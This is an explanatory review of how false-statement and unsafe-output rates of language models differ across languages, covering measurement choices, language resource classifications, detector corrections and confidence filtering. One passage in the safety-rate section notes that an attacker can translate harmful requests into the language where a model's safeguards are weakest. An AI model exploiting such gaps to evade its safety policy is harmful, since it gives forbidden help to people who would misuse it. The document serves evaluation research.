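# How hallucination and unsafe-output rates of language models vary by language

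## What is being counted, and what makes a language low-resource?

Two of the best-known failures of large language models are stating falsehoods and giving help that a safety policy forbids. People use these models in many languages, but researchers have measured both failures mostly in English. Since about 2023, a growing number of studies have repeated the measurements in other languages, with conflicting results. Some find failure rates several times higher in languages with little digital text, some find no relation to the amount of text, and a few find higher rates in English.

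Risk analyses use measured failure rates to estimate how often failures occur. When people use a product in twenty languages but its failure rate was measured in English, an analyst has to decide whether that rate is a good enough estimate for the other nineteen. The language gap is the difference between a model's failure rate in a given language and its rate in English. A rate pooled across all twenty languages can hide this gap. If English makes up nine tenths of the test, a model can fail three times as often in a language with a small share and barely change the pooled rate.

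### False statements and forbidden help

A hallucination is model output that is false about the world or unfaithful to a source in the prompt. Thoresen and Smart (2026) give an example of each in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*. A model makes a factuality error if it places the Eiffel Tower in London, whatever the prompt contained. It makes a faithfulness error if it summarises a passage about climate change and adds a claim that is not in the passage, even if the claim is true.

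A summary can also be faithful but false, if it copies a mistake from its source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition of hallucination has shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing. It describes one proposal to exclude factual error from the term, because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, while judging hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use. The distinction matters for comparing languages, because there is no obvious reason for the language gap to be the same size on factuality and faithfulness tests. A factuality test in Icelandic measures what the model can recall when asked in Icelandic, while a faithfulness test measures whether it can read an Icelandic passage.

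An unsafe output is a response that gives harmful help or content that a safety policy forbids, so the count depends on the policy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for instance, reports how often responses avoid content that the company's own policy disallows. Academic studies use their own lists of unsafe categories. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers and found lists ranging from one broad category to 44 detailed ones, with names and definitions that vary enough to make merging the datasets difficult. The same 5 percent rate can therefore refer to very different content, such as insults or weapons instructions.

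### Failures divided by opportunities

A rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. There are several reasonable ways to count opportunities for false statements, and the choice can change which of two languages has the higher rate.

In a hypothetical test, a model gets the same 100 questions in English and in language B. In English it answers all of them, with eight claims per answer; 40 of the 800 claims are false, and they appear in 30 of the answers. In B it answers 60 questions and declines 40. It makes three claims per answer, and 18 of the 180 claims are false, spread over 15 answers. Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens. The false part of a claim, such as a name or a date, takes 12 tokens in either language. A whole claim takes 20 tokens in English but 40 in B, because the model's tokeniser splits B's ordinary words into smaller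 pieces.

| Denominator | English | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 480 of 16,000 (3%) | 216 of 7,200 (3%) |
| Claims | 40 of 800 (5%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Questions answered | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| All responses, including refusals to answer | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

B's hallucination rate is twice that of English per claim, half that of English per response, and the same per token. The per-claim rate is relevant to someone who looks up single facts, and the per-response rate to an operator who wants to know how many users receive at least one false statement.

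OpenAI's published figures on factual errors in real ChatGPT traffic show the same effect. Among the older models, o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7 against 12.9 percent), but a higher share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0 against 20.6 percent). The differences are small, but one likely reason for the reversal is that o3's responses also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8), and a response with more claims has more chances to include a wrong one.

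Between languages, the denominator can change the size of a gap even where it leaves the order alone. Thoresen and Smart report both a token rate and an answer rate for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. By token, Icelandic looks about twice as bad as Danish, at 36 percent against 17. By the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token the figures are 60 and 52 percent, which is hardly a dramatic difference. They also warn that languages with little training text tend to need more tokens per sentence, and that this can inflate token-level rates. (In the invented case it pulled B's rate down. The direction depends on whether the false words or the true ones break into more pieces.)

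Raw counts of false tokens are an even worse way to compare languages. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that models write longer answers in languages they handle well, and so produce more false tokens in them, but not at a higher rate per token.

Questions that a model declines to answer need to be counted separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to short factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. On one test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent of questions and o4-mini on 1 percent. An error rate based only on answered questions would cover 48 of every 100 questions for the first model and 99 for the second, which makes the two rates hard to compare. The same problem affects comparisons between languages if a single model abstains more often in some languages than in others.

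### Harmful requests, refusals and total traffic

Safety tests mostly send a model requests that are harmful by design. The harmful-response rate is the share of those requests that receive unsafe output. It is a conditional rate: it describes what happens once somebody has made a harmful request, and it contains no information about how often people make one. The share of all traffic that ends in unsafe output is a different quantity:

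unsafe share of traffic = (share of requests that are harmful × harmful-response rate) + (share that are harmless × rate of unsafe output on harmless requests)

This example uses invented numbers and covers only the first term. In English, one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model helps with 2 percent of those, which makes 20 unsafe outputs per million requests. In language B, one request in 10,000 is harmful and the model helps with 10 percent of those, which makes 10 per million. The model is five times as likely to help with a harmful request in B, but it produces half as many unsafe outputs per million requests.

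The traffic rate is useful for estimating ordinary exposure, but it is of little use for assessing the risk from a determined attacker, who can run an English request through a translation service and pick whichever language works. The conditional rate in the weakest language is the better measure of that risk.

A refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. In languages the model handles badly, the remaining responses are not all unsafe, because some are gibberish, off topic or in the wrong language. These unusable responses are neither refusals nor help. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 95 and helps with 5. In language B, which it handles badly, it refuses 55, helps with 5 and produces nonsense for 40. The refusal rate is 40 points lower in B than in English, but the harmful-response rate is 5% in both.

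In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) sent five models 100 harmful prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages, along with 100 harmless prompts that look harmful. They labelled each response as accepted, rejected or unclear. The harmless prompts measure over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. Without them, a model that refused every prompt in Maltese would appear very safe in that language.

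### Resource level

"Low-resource" is the usual explanation for a bad result outside English, but the term is used loosely. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on language technology and found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages, which range from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

A language's resource level is the amount of digital text that exists in it. Most studies of failure rates approximate this with the language's share of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages often used as training data. Common Crawl (2024) runs a language detector on the HTML pages it collects and reports the percentage of pages that are mainly in each language. The detector recognises 160 languages, so any other language has no reported share, however many pages exist in it.

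Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Beyond English*, followed earlier work in calling a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1 percent of the archive and medium-resource if it makes up between 0.1 and 1 percent. They split the rest into low and "extremely low" at 0.01 percent. Kanepajs and colleagues, and Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, still use three bands, with everything below 0.1 percent counted as low.

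The main alternative comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020). *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* sorts languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets each has in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text. Class 5 holds seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 4 holds 18, with plenty of raw text but fewer labelled datasets. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88 percent of those in the study, with virtually no digital data. About a billion people speak them.

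The two schemes do not match. The speaker numbers and archive shares below come from Lai and colleagues, and the speaker numbers include second-language speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Band | Joshi class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 30 | 2.06% | high | 4 |
| Arabic | 274 | 0.67% | medium | 5 |
| Hindi | 602 | 0.16% | medium | 4 |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.093% | low | 3 |
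| Swahili | 71 | 0.0077% | low | 2 |

Arabic is in the top class of one scheme and the middle band of the other. Bengali misses the medium band by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Hindi has been classified at all three levels. *MUG-Eval* (2025), using another published classification, lists it as high-resource. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it as medium, at 0.20 percent of an early-2025 crawl. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) lists it as low, because only 0.04 percent of websites are in Hindi, and notes that no universal cutoff exists. So when one paper reports that models fail more often in low-resource languages and another reports that they do not, Hindi may count as low-resource in one but not the other. Results for named languages are safer to compare than results for bands.

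The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. Swedish has 13 million speakers and more than four times Hindi's share of the archive. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch and Somali, which have about 29 and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 5,500. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that only about 3 percent of the languages it classes as large and stable appear in Common Crawl at all. Across the languages with usable data, Massoud and Ahmadi found a rank correlation of 0.456 between number of speakers and their own resource score, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of the mismatch comes from how data is labelled. Malay scores badly in their index partly because researchers label most of the relevant data as Indonesian.

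Official support for a language also doesn't measure its resource level. Massoud and Ahmadi point out that a developer's list of supported languages reflects which languages were in the training data, but not how much data each had or how well the model performs in them. Models can also do comparatively well in languages missing from the list. In a study of 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found the lowest average hallucination rates in two Gemma models, from a family whose declared support covered only English.

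Even a carefully measured crawl share is only a proxy for a model's training data, which developers seldom publish. Yoo and colleagues studied Qwen3, a model from a Chinese lab, and found that Chinese did not fit the relationship between internal representations and crawl share that held for the other languages. They suggest that the model's training data probably contained a larger share of Chinese than the public web does.

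### Judge models and translated tests

Kanepajs and colleagues produced 24,000 responses in 24 languages for about $135 in model fees. Having people read them all would have cost far more. Like most such studies, theirs used a judge model, which is a language model that labels each response according to written rules. The judge, GPT-4o mini, gave much the same labels as a stronger model on a sample, but the researchers did not check either model against human readers. Judge models also make mistakes, possibly more in some languages than in others.

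The questions are usually written in English first. The simplest method is to machine-translate an English benchmark and send the translated prompts to the model. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe more careful methods. Some teams have people check a sample of the translations, others pay for manual translation, and others adapt prompts to local circumstances or write new ones. Translation can change what a prompt asks for. Kanepajs and colleagues found that two of 19 "harmful" Latvian prompts that models had accepted had become harmless when translated from English. Direct translation also leaves out common habits of real users, such as mixing two languages in one message (code-switching) or writing Hindi in Latin letters (transliteration).

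No test exists for most languages. Of the safety datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 89.7 percent include at least one language from Joshi's class 5 (the best-resourced), and 7.7 percent include at least one from class 0 (the least-resourced). Massoud and Ahmadi looked for 8,168 languages in nine widely multilingual benchmarks of all kinds and found 210.

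## How much do factual error rates differ between languages?

Published estimates range from no consistent difference to a factor of ten or more. Ul Islam and colleagues studied 30 languages and found no relation between a language's hallucination rate and its resource level. Thoresen and Smart gave models a passage to read and found hallucinations in roughly ten times as many answers in Icelandic as in English. Both groups used trained detectors to find the errors, and detectors make mistakes, so the rates are hard to compare without knowing how each was measured.

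### Estimating a rate in 30 languages

ul Islam and colleagues wanted a rate for open questions that a model answers at length and from memory. They sampled 25,685 articles from 30 language editions of Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write questions that the articles could answer, 51,133 in all. In a hand check covering five languages, the article did contain the answer for 98 percent of the questions. They then put the questions to 11 open models from six families, none with more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and a rough measure of its size).

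There were too many long answers to check by hand, so the researchers trained a language model to detect hallucinations. It reads each answer alongside the Wikipedia text and marks each token as hallucinated or not. For training, they machine-translated about 30,000 English examples with planted errors into all 30 languages.

The detector misses some hallucinations and flags some accurate text, so its raw count needs correcting for precision (the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags). The researchers measured both in each language by having GPT-4 write answers to 300 questions and then insert errors in known places. For Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, they also paid people to mark the errors by hand.

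Multiplying the number of flagged tokens by precision gives the number of correct flags. Recall is the number of correct flags divided by the number of hallucinated tokens, so dividing the correct flags by recall gives all the hallucinated tokens, including those the detector missed. Dividing again by the total number of tokens gives the rate:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

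Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens in some language and the detector flags 8,000 of them, with a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 75 percent. Then 7,200 of the flags are correct. These are 75 percent of all the hallucinated tokens, so the text contains 9,600 hallucinated tokens, a rate of 9.6 percent.

The models' average hallucination rates across languages were between 7 and 12 percent of tokens. Rates for individual languages ranged from 5.83 percent in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.81 percent in Hebrew. Neither a language's share of Common Crawl nor the size of its Wikipedia correlated with its rate. As a group, models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters hallucinated significantly more than those with 7 to 9 billion. Models that officially support more languages also had higher rates. That correlation was strong (0.88), but the reported p-value of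 0.049 is what five data points would give, so some other difference between a few model families could easily explain it.

### How much of the ranking comes from the correction?

Most of the nearly threefold difference between the highest rate in this study (Hebrew) and the lowest (Sindhi) comes from a correction for the detector's errors. The researchers multiplied the share of tokens the detector flagged by its precision divided by its recall. In Hebrew, precision was 83 percent and recall only 33 percent, for a factor of about 2.5. In Sindhi, the figures were 82 and 69 percent, for a factor of about 1.2. Dividing the published rates by these factors shows that the detector flagged roughly 6.7 percent of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9 percent in Sindhi.

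The correction is right if the detector misses two thirds of the false tokens in Hebrew answers. But that figure comes from errors GPT-4 inserted into its own Hebrew text, which may be harder or easier to detect than the errors small models make naturally. If recall on natural errors were 66 percent, the Hebrew rate would fall to 8.4 percent, which is unremarkable.

ul Islam and colleagues defend the planted errors with a comparison. For three models in the five languages with human labels, they calculated each rate twice, once with precision and recall measured against GPT-4's labels and once against the human ones. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.83. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both versions of each rate start from the same number of flagged tokens. They would correlate to some extent even if the correction factors had nothing to do with each other. The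 factors can be worked out from the published precision and recall:

| Language | Factor from GPT-4's labels | Factor from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 |

If the detector flagged 10 percent of tokens in both German and Turkish, GPT-4's labels would give rates of 10.4 percent for German and 10.7 percent for Turkish. The human labels would give 7.9 and 11.9 percent, making the Turkish rate about 50 percent higher. The remaining 25 languages, including Hebrew and Sindhi, have no human labels to check against.

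Using precision at all is also a problem, because it depends on how common hallucinations are in the text, and the test passages were deliberately filled with them using GPT-4. A hypothetical detector that catches 75 percent of false tokens and wrongly flags 3 percent of true ones has a precision of 91 percent on a test text in which 30 percent of tokens are false. The last column shows the result of applying that 91 percent to text with fewer errors.

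| Tokens that are false | Tokens flagged | Actual precision | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (test text) | 24.6% | 91% | 30% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 74% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 6.6% | 57% | 8.0% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 3.7% |

Because the detector wrongly flags some sound text, even a model that never hallucinated would get a rate of 3.7 percent. If the true rates in two languages were 5 and 10 percent, the second would appear only about one and a half times as high as the first. The published rates are therefore probably too high overall. It is harder to tell whether they understate the differences between languages, because the share of sound text that a detector wrongly flags can also vary by language. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) reports that models prompted to detect hallucinations were most accurate in English and least accurate in Hindi.

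### What counts as a hallucination, and in which languages

The detector's training labels define hallucination broadly. They include subjective statements and claims that the reference text neither supports nor contradicts, which aren't necessarily false. Almost a third of the 5,777 passages that human annotators marked in the five languages fell into these two categories. A model with extensive knowledge of a subject may add true details that the Wikipedia text lacks, and the detector may flag them as hallucinations. Models write longer answers in high-resource languages, which leaves more room for such details. This could raise the measured rates for those languages and hide a higher rate of factual errors in the others.

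The choice of languages also limits the result. Ul Islam and colleagues planned to cover more language families, but found that even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote poor text in languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil. They could not test a detector without usable text, so they left these languages out. The study therefore has no data on the languages in which models are weakest, where high rates seem most likely. It also has no English rate, so it cannot show how much other languages differ from English.

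Each language also had its own questions, drawn from its own Wikipedia. The Hebrew questions came from 999 articles and the Hindi ones from 186, because few Hindi articles passed the filters for length and quality. If the Sindhi articles produced easier questions than the Hebrew articles, the Sindhi rate would be lower for reasons unrelated to the language.

For these reasons, the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that resource level is irrelevant. Random error in the correction factors would weaken even a real correlation. The figures are also a poor basis for calling Hebrew unusually risky or Sindhi unusually safe.

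### Where lower-resource languages do worse

Thoresen and Smart measured how faithfully models answer from a given text, not how well they recall facts. Each prompt contained a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appeared word for word in the passage, and there were 1,000 test questions per language. To train a detector for each language, they had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to include errors, some subtle and some obvious. They then ran the detectors on answers from five models. The table shows the share of answers with at least one flagged token. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

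| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model had its lowest error rate in English and its highest in Icelandic. The gap between the two shrinks from 53 percentage points in the smallest model to 16 in the largest. The Icelandic rate is between 6 and 18 times the English rate, with no clear trend by model size, and the English rates are so low that rounding alone changes this ratio a lot.

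These are raw flags, not corrected for precision or recall. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may inflate the rates, particularly in lower-resource languages. When they compared candidate detectors, the one they chose labelled about 90 percent of tokens correctly in Danish and German, but the comparison did not include Icelandic.

Still, false alarms cannot explain all of the smallest model's gap between Icelandic and English. The detector flagged 15 percent of the best model's Icelandic tokens and 36 percent of the smallest model's. If the detector raises false alarms equally often for both models, then even if every flag on the best model was wrong, at least 21 percent of the smallest model's Icelandic tokens were real hallucinations. In English, the detector flagged only 3 percent of the smallest model's tokens. For the larger models, the gap could be much smaller than the table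 suggests.

Error rates also showed a gradient across languages in a test of single facts. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) links entries in Wikidata, an open database of facts, to the passages that state them in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. The researchers asked two models about 2,000 of these facts, spread over three tiers of languages from best- to least-resourced, without giving them any source text. The rates below cover only the questions that the models answered.

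| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

Refusals barely affect the comparison, since neither model declined more than 3.5 percent of the questions in any tier. Low refusal rates seem to be common. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) reports that models seldom decline multilingual tasks and usually fail by producing wrong output. The rise from 22 to 44 percent is also too large to be due to chance, given several hundred questions per tier.

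The link between the rise and the language of the prompt is less certain. Shen and colleagues built their questions from English labels, and their example, about Albert Einstein's date of birth, is in English. If all the questions were in English, the tiers differ in how obscure the facts are, not in language. The paper also describes Tier 1 inconsistently, as English in the main text and as a group of ten languages elsewhere. The result is good evidence that models are less accurate on subjects from less-resourced parts of Wikipedia, but weaker evidence that asking the same question in another language doubles the error rate.

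The kind of fact affected the error rate at least as much as the tier did. In the first tier, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2 percent of questions about dates and periods but on 12.8 percent of questions about places. Two languages could easily show different error rates just because they were tested on different mixtures of facts.

### Can the results be reconciled?

The obvious explanation for the conflict is that the studies used different tasks, and task certainly has a large effect on the error rate. *HalluScore* (2026) tested a range of models on Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 made factual errors at a rate of 25.15 percent and faithfulness errors at a rate of 0.73 percent. Claude Opus had rates of 33.01 and 0.85 percent. The error rate for the same model in the same language can therefore differ more than thirtyfold depending on which type of error is measured.

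But the difference in task doesn't predict the pattern across languages. The reading test produced the steep gradient, and the larger of the two memory tests produced none. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since a reading test supplies the facts, while a model answering from memory may lack them where training text is scarce.

Differences in whether errors were counted per token or per answer don't explain the conflict either. Thoresen and Smart found that Icelandic had the highest error rate on both measures. Ul Islam and colleagues counted errors only per token. Counting per answer would probably have widened the disagreement, because answers in well-resourced languages are longer and so have more chances to contain an error.

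Model size doesn't explain the difference between the studies either. In the reading test, the smallest model had the widest gap in percentage points. The models in the 30-language study have 2 to 9 billion parameters, which puts them between the two smallest models in the reading test, so a large gap would be expected there too.

The 30-language study did not include the languages that models handle worst, gave each language different questions, and used correction factors with errors as large as many of the differences between languages. The reading test covered only four languages, which would fall into the expected order by chance one time in 24. A real disadvantage for low-resource languages seems more likely than not, at least for small models, but neither study shows how large it is for a typical language. Both studies also used models far weaker than those most people now use.

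### Current models on a translated exam

The most recent figures by language for frontier models come from a developer, Anthropic. Its documentation page *Multilingual support* gives results for four current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a 42-language version of MMLU, which is a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. The page lists 15 languages and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. Of these languages, Yoruba has the lowest score for every model, with Claude Fable 5.2 reaching 98.5 percent of its English score and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaching 87.0 percent.

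Relative scores make gaps in error rates look small. A score of 87 percent sounds like a loss of about an eighth, but what matters for risk is how many more answers are wrong. If a model's English accuracy is *a* and its relative score in another language is *r*, then its accuracy there is *r* × *a*, and

error ratio = (1 − *r* × *a*) / (1 − *a*)

The page does not give the English accuracy, so this calculation assumes 90 percent. A relative score of 87.0 then means an accuracy of 78.3 percent, and the error rate more than doubles, from 10 to 21.7 percent. The next table assumes 90 percent for both models, although the smaller one probably scores lower in English.

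| Language | Fable 5.2, relative score | Fable 5.2, implied errors | Haiku 5.5, relative score | Haiku 5.5, implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 10.2% | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 10.5% | 96.6% | 13.1% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 10.7% | 95.4% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 10.7% | 94.0% | 15.4% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 11.4% | 87.0% | 21.7% |

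The ratio of a model's error rate in another language to its error rate in English depends heavily on the assumed English accuracy. For Haiku 5.5 in Yoruba, the error rate is 1.7 times the English rate if English accuracy is 85 percent, and 3.5 times if it is 95 percent. The same relative loss of accuracy multiplies errors more when the model makes fewer errors in English.

For Fable 5.2, the gap is small in all 15 languages. In Yoruba it is about 1.4 percentage points under the 90 percent assumption. Anthropic leaves out questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7 percent of the questions behind each score, so the excluded share can be as large as the gap. Across the four models, weaker models lose more outside English, which matches what Thoresen and Smart found for smaller models. Switching from the strongest model to a cheaper one may barely change the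 error rate in Spanish but double it in Yoruba.

These exam scores are useful for spotting the languages in which a model is weak, but they aren't hallucination rates, because they don't measure the share of false statements in its ordinary answers. A multiple-choice exam lists the correct answer among the options, so a model can find it by guessing or by ruling out the others. The model also doesn't have to write any claims of its own. A model that picks the right dynasty from four options may still invent a ruler when a user asks for a paragraph about that dynasty.

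### News questions and open answers

Results can differ for questions closer to everyday use. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots with web search on 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026. Each question had five options and was about a story published that day by one of the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian or Turkish services. These services publish separate local journalism, not translations of the same stories. The table shows the share of wrong answers, converted from accuracy, for four of the languages. Each figure is based on 350 questions.

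| Chatbot | English | Arabic | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.0% | 9.1% | 2.6% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 12.6% | 13.1% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.7% | 29.4% | 31.7% | 45.4% |

In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Hindi was the worst language for all six chatbots, with error rates 1.8 to 4.5 times those in English. Average error rates in the other four languages were within 2.4 percentage points of the English average. Two chatbots made slightly fewer errors in Arabic and Russian than in English, though differences of about one point could be chance. These results only partly fit earlier research. In 2024, *Multi-FAct* scored models' long answers with a method developed for biographies, and Suzgun and colleagues summarise its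 result as a systematic advantage for English.

The Hindi penalty in the news test is surprisingly large given the exam results, where Hindi was almost level with French. The chatbots in the news test are older than the Claude models in Anthropic's table, which may explain part of the difference. The task probably explains more, since Suzgun and colleagues trace most of the errors to the search step rather than to poor Hindi. BBC Hindi also ran more stories on topics that the chatbots handled badly in every language, such as local news and transport. The gap narrowed when stories on similar topics were compared, but it did not close.

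The multiple-choice format raised the chatbots' scores here too. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent, so the share of wrong answers more than doubled. The drop varied by language, and GPT-5 lost about 15 points overall but 32 in Arabic. With 25 questions per language, the Arabic drop amounts to eight answers, too few for a reliable figure. Still, it suggests that a language gap measured with options may change size without them.

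For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters rate the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The journalists found significant problems with accuracy in 20 percent of the answers overall, and in 8 to 40 percent at individual broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would put nearly all of the broadcasters' figures between 12 and 28 percent, so some of the spread is real. It may reflect the journalists as much as the languages, since different people did the rating at each broadcaster. The EBU report cautions against using the results to compare languages.

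There are still few open-answer tests that put the same questions to models in many languages, and in one of them a model did clearly worse in English than in Hindi. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,471 short factual questions about India from textbooks and exam materials and had GPT-5.4 Mini translate them into 19 Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, gave a wrong or otherwise unacceptable answer to 37.8 percent of the questions in English and 33.1 percent in Hindi. It did better in Hindi in eight of the nine subjects, with the largest difference in law.

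Not every model did better in Hindi. Sarvam 30B, which its Indian developer trained specifically on Indian languages, failed on 51.3 percent of the questions in English and about 61 percent in Hindi, an estimate based on its scores in the nine subjects. So neither the subject matter nor the translation made Hindi easier for every model. A judge model from the Gemma family marked the answers, and it may have been more lenient in one language.

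The paper's scores for some other languages call for more caution. For example, Gemma's reported accuracy on the 153 commerce questions in Assamese is 70.1 percent, but no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage. Its English and Hindi scores do correspond to whole numbers.

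## Can a model's confidence hold back wrong answers equally well in every language?

Most tests of factual accuracy require the model to answer every question, but a product can decline to answer when the model's confidence is low, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. The error rate users see then depends on how often the model is wrong and how well its confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. Most studies find that confidence separates them less well outside English, so the same safeguard either lets more errors through or holds back more correct answers.

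### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Researchers can get a confidence score from a model by reading the probability it assigns to its chosen answer (token probability), asking it to state its confidence as a percentage (verbalised confidence), or asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree (self-consistency).

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better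 than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers rather than holds back.

A model can be calibrated and still be unable to rank its answers. Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 questions and get 30 right. Model X, an example from Grimbly's *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), gives every answer 30 percent confidence. Model Y gives 90 percent confidence to 20 answers, 18 of them right, and 15 percent to the other 80, 12 of them right.

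| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Coverage with at most 10% errors | 0% | 20% |

Model X can only answer everything, with 70 percent errors, or nothing. Model Y can answer its 20 confident questions and get two wrong.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of open models. Of the 14 languages other than English in its main table, Llama 3 was best calibrated in Yoruba, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8 percent against an average of 23 percent. But it answered only 27 percent of the four-option questions correctly in Yoruba, barely better than guessing. Despite the low calibration error, its confidence was not useful for filtering out wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

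### Sixteen African languages

Grimbly measured the effect of poor ranking using AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option exam questions that professionals translated into 16 African languages. He asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, so that a model's preference for option A would average out. His main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

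Average accuracy was 69 percent in English and 35 percent in the African languages. With token probability as the confidence score, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. On a second test, of whether one sentence follows from another, AUROC was 0.78 and 0.58.

To show what this means for an operator, Grimbly defined a measure called coverage-to-match-risk. It is the largest share of questions a model can answer in another language, starting with those it is most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. The English rate is measured with the model answering every question.

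For the African languages, that share was 7.6 percent (95 percent interval 5.1 to 10.4). Swahili did best at about 20 percent, and most languages were below 10 percent.

Part of the loss comes from low accuracy, which no confidence ranking could fix. Qwen3-32B answers 80 percent of questions correctly in English and 40 percent in the African languages. With a perfect ranking, it could answer at most 50 of every 100 African-language questions, 40 right and 10 wrong, while matching its English error rate of 20 percent. In general, this ceiling is a model's accuracy in the African languages divided by its accuracy in English. The ceilings below use rounded accuracies.

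| Model | English accuracy | African accuracy | African AUROC | Ceiling | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55% | 31% | 0.54 | 56% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 33% | 0.60 | 54% | 12% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 38% | 0.63 | 55% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82% | 39% | 0.63 | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 40% | 0.63 | 50% | 9% |

Averaged over all seven models, the ceiling was 50.8 percent, so accuracy and ranking each account for about half of the shortfall.

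If anything, these figures overstate coverage. The English error rates used as limits were between 18 and 45 percent, far too high for most uses, and a stricter limit could only reduce coverage. Grimbly also set each cut-off using knowledge of which answers were right, which an operator would not have for new questions.

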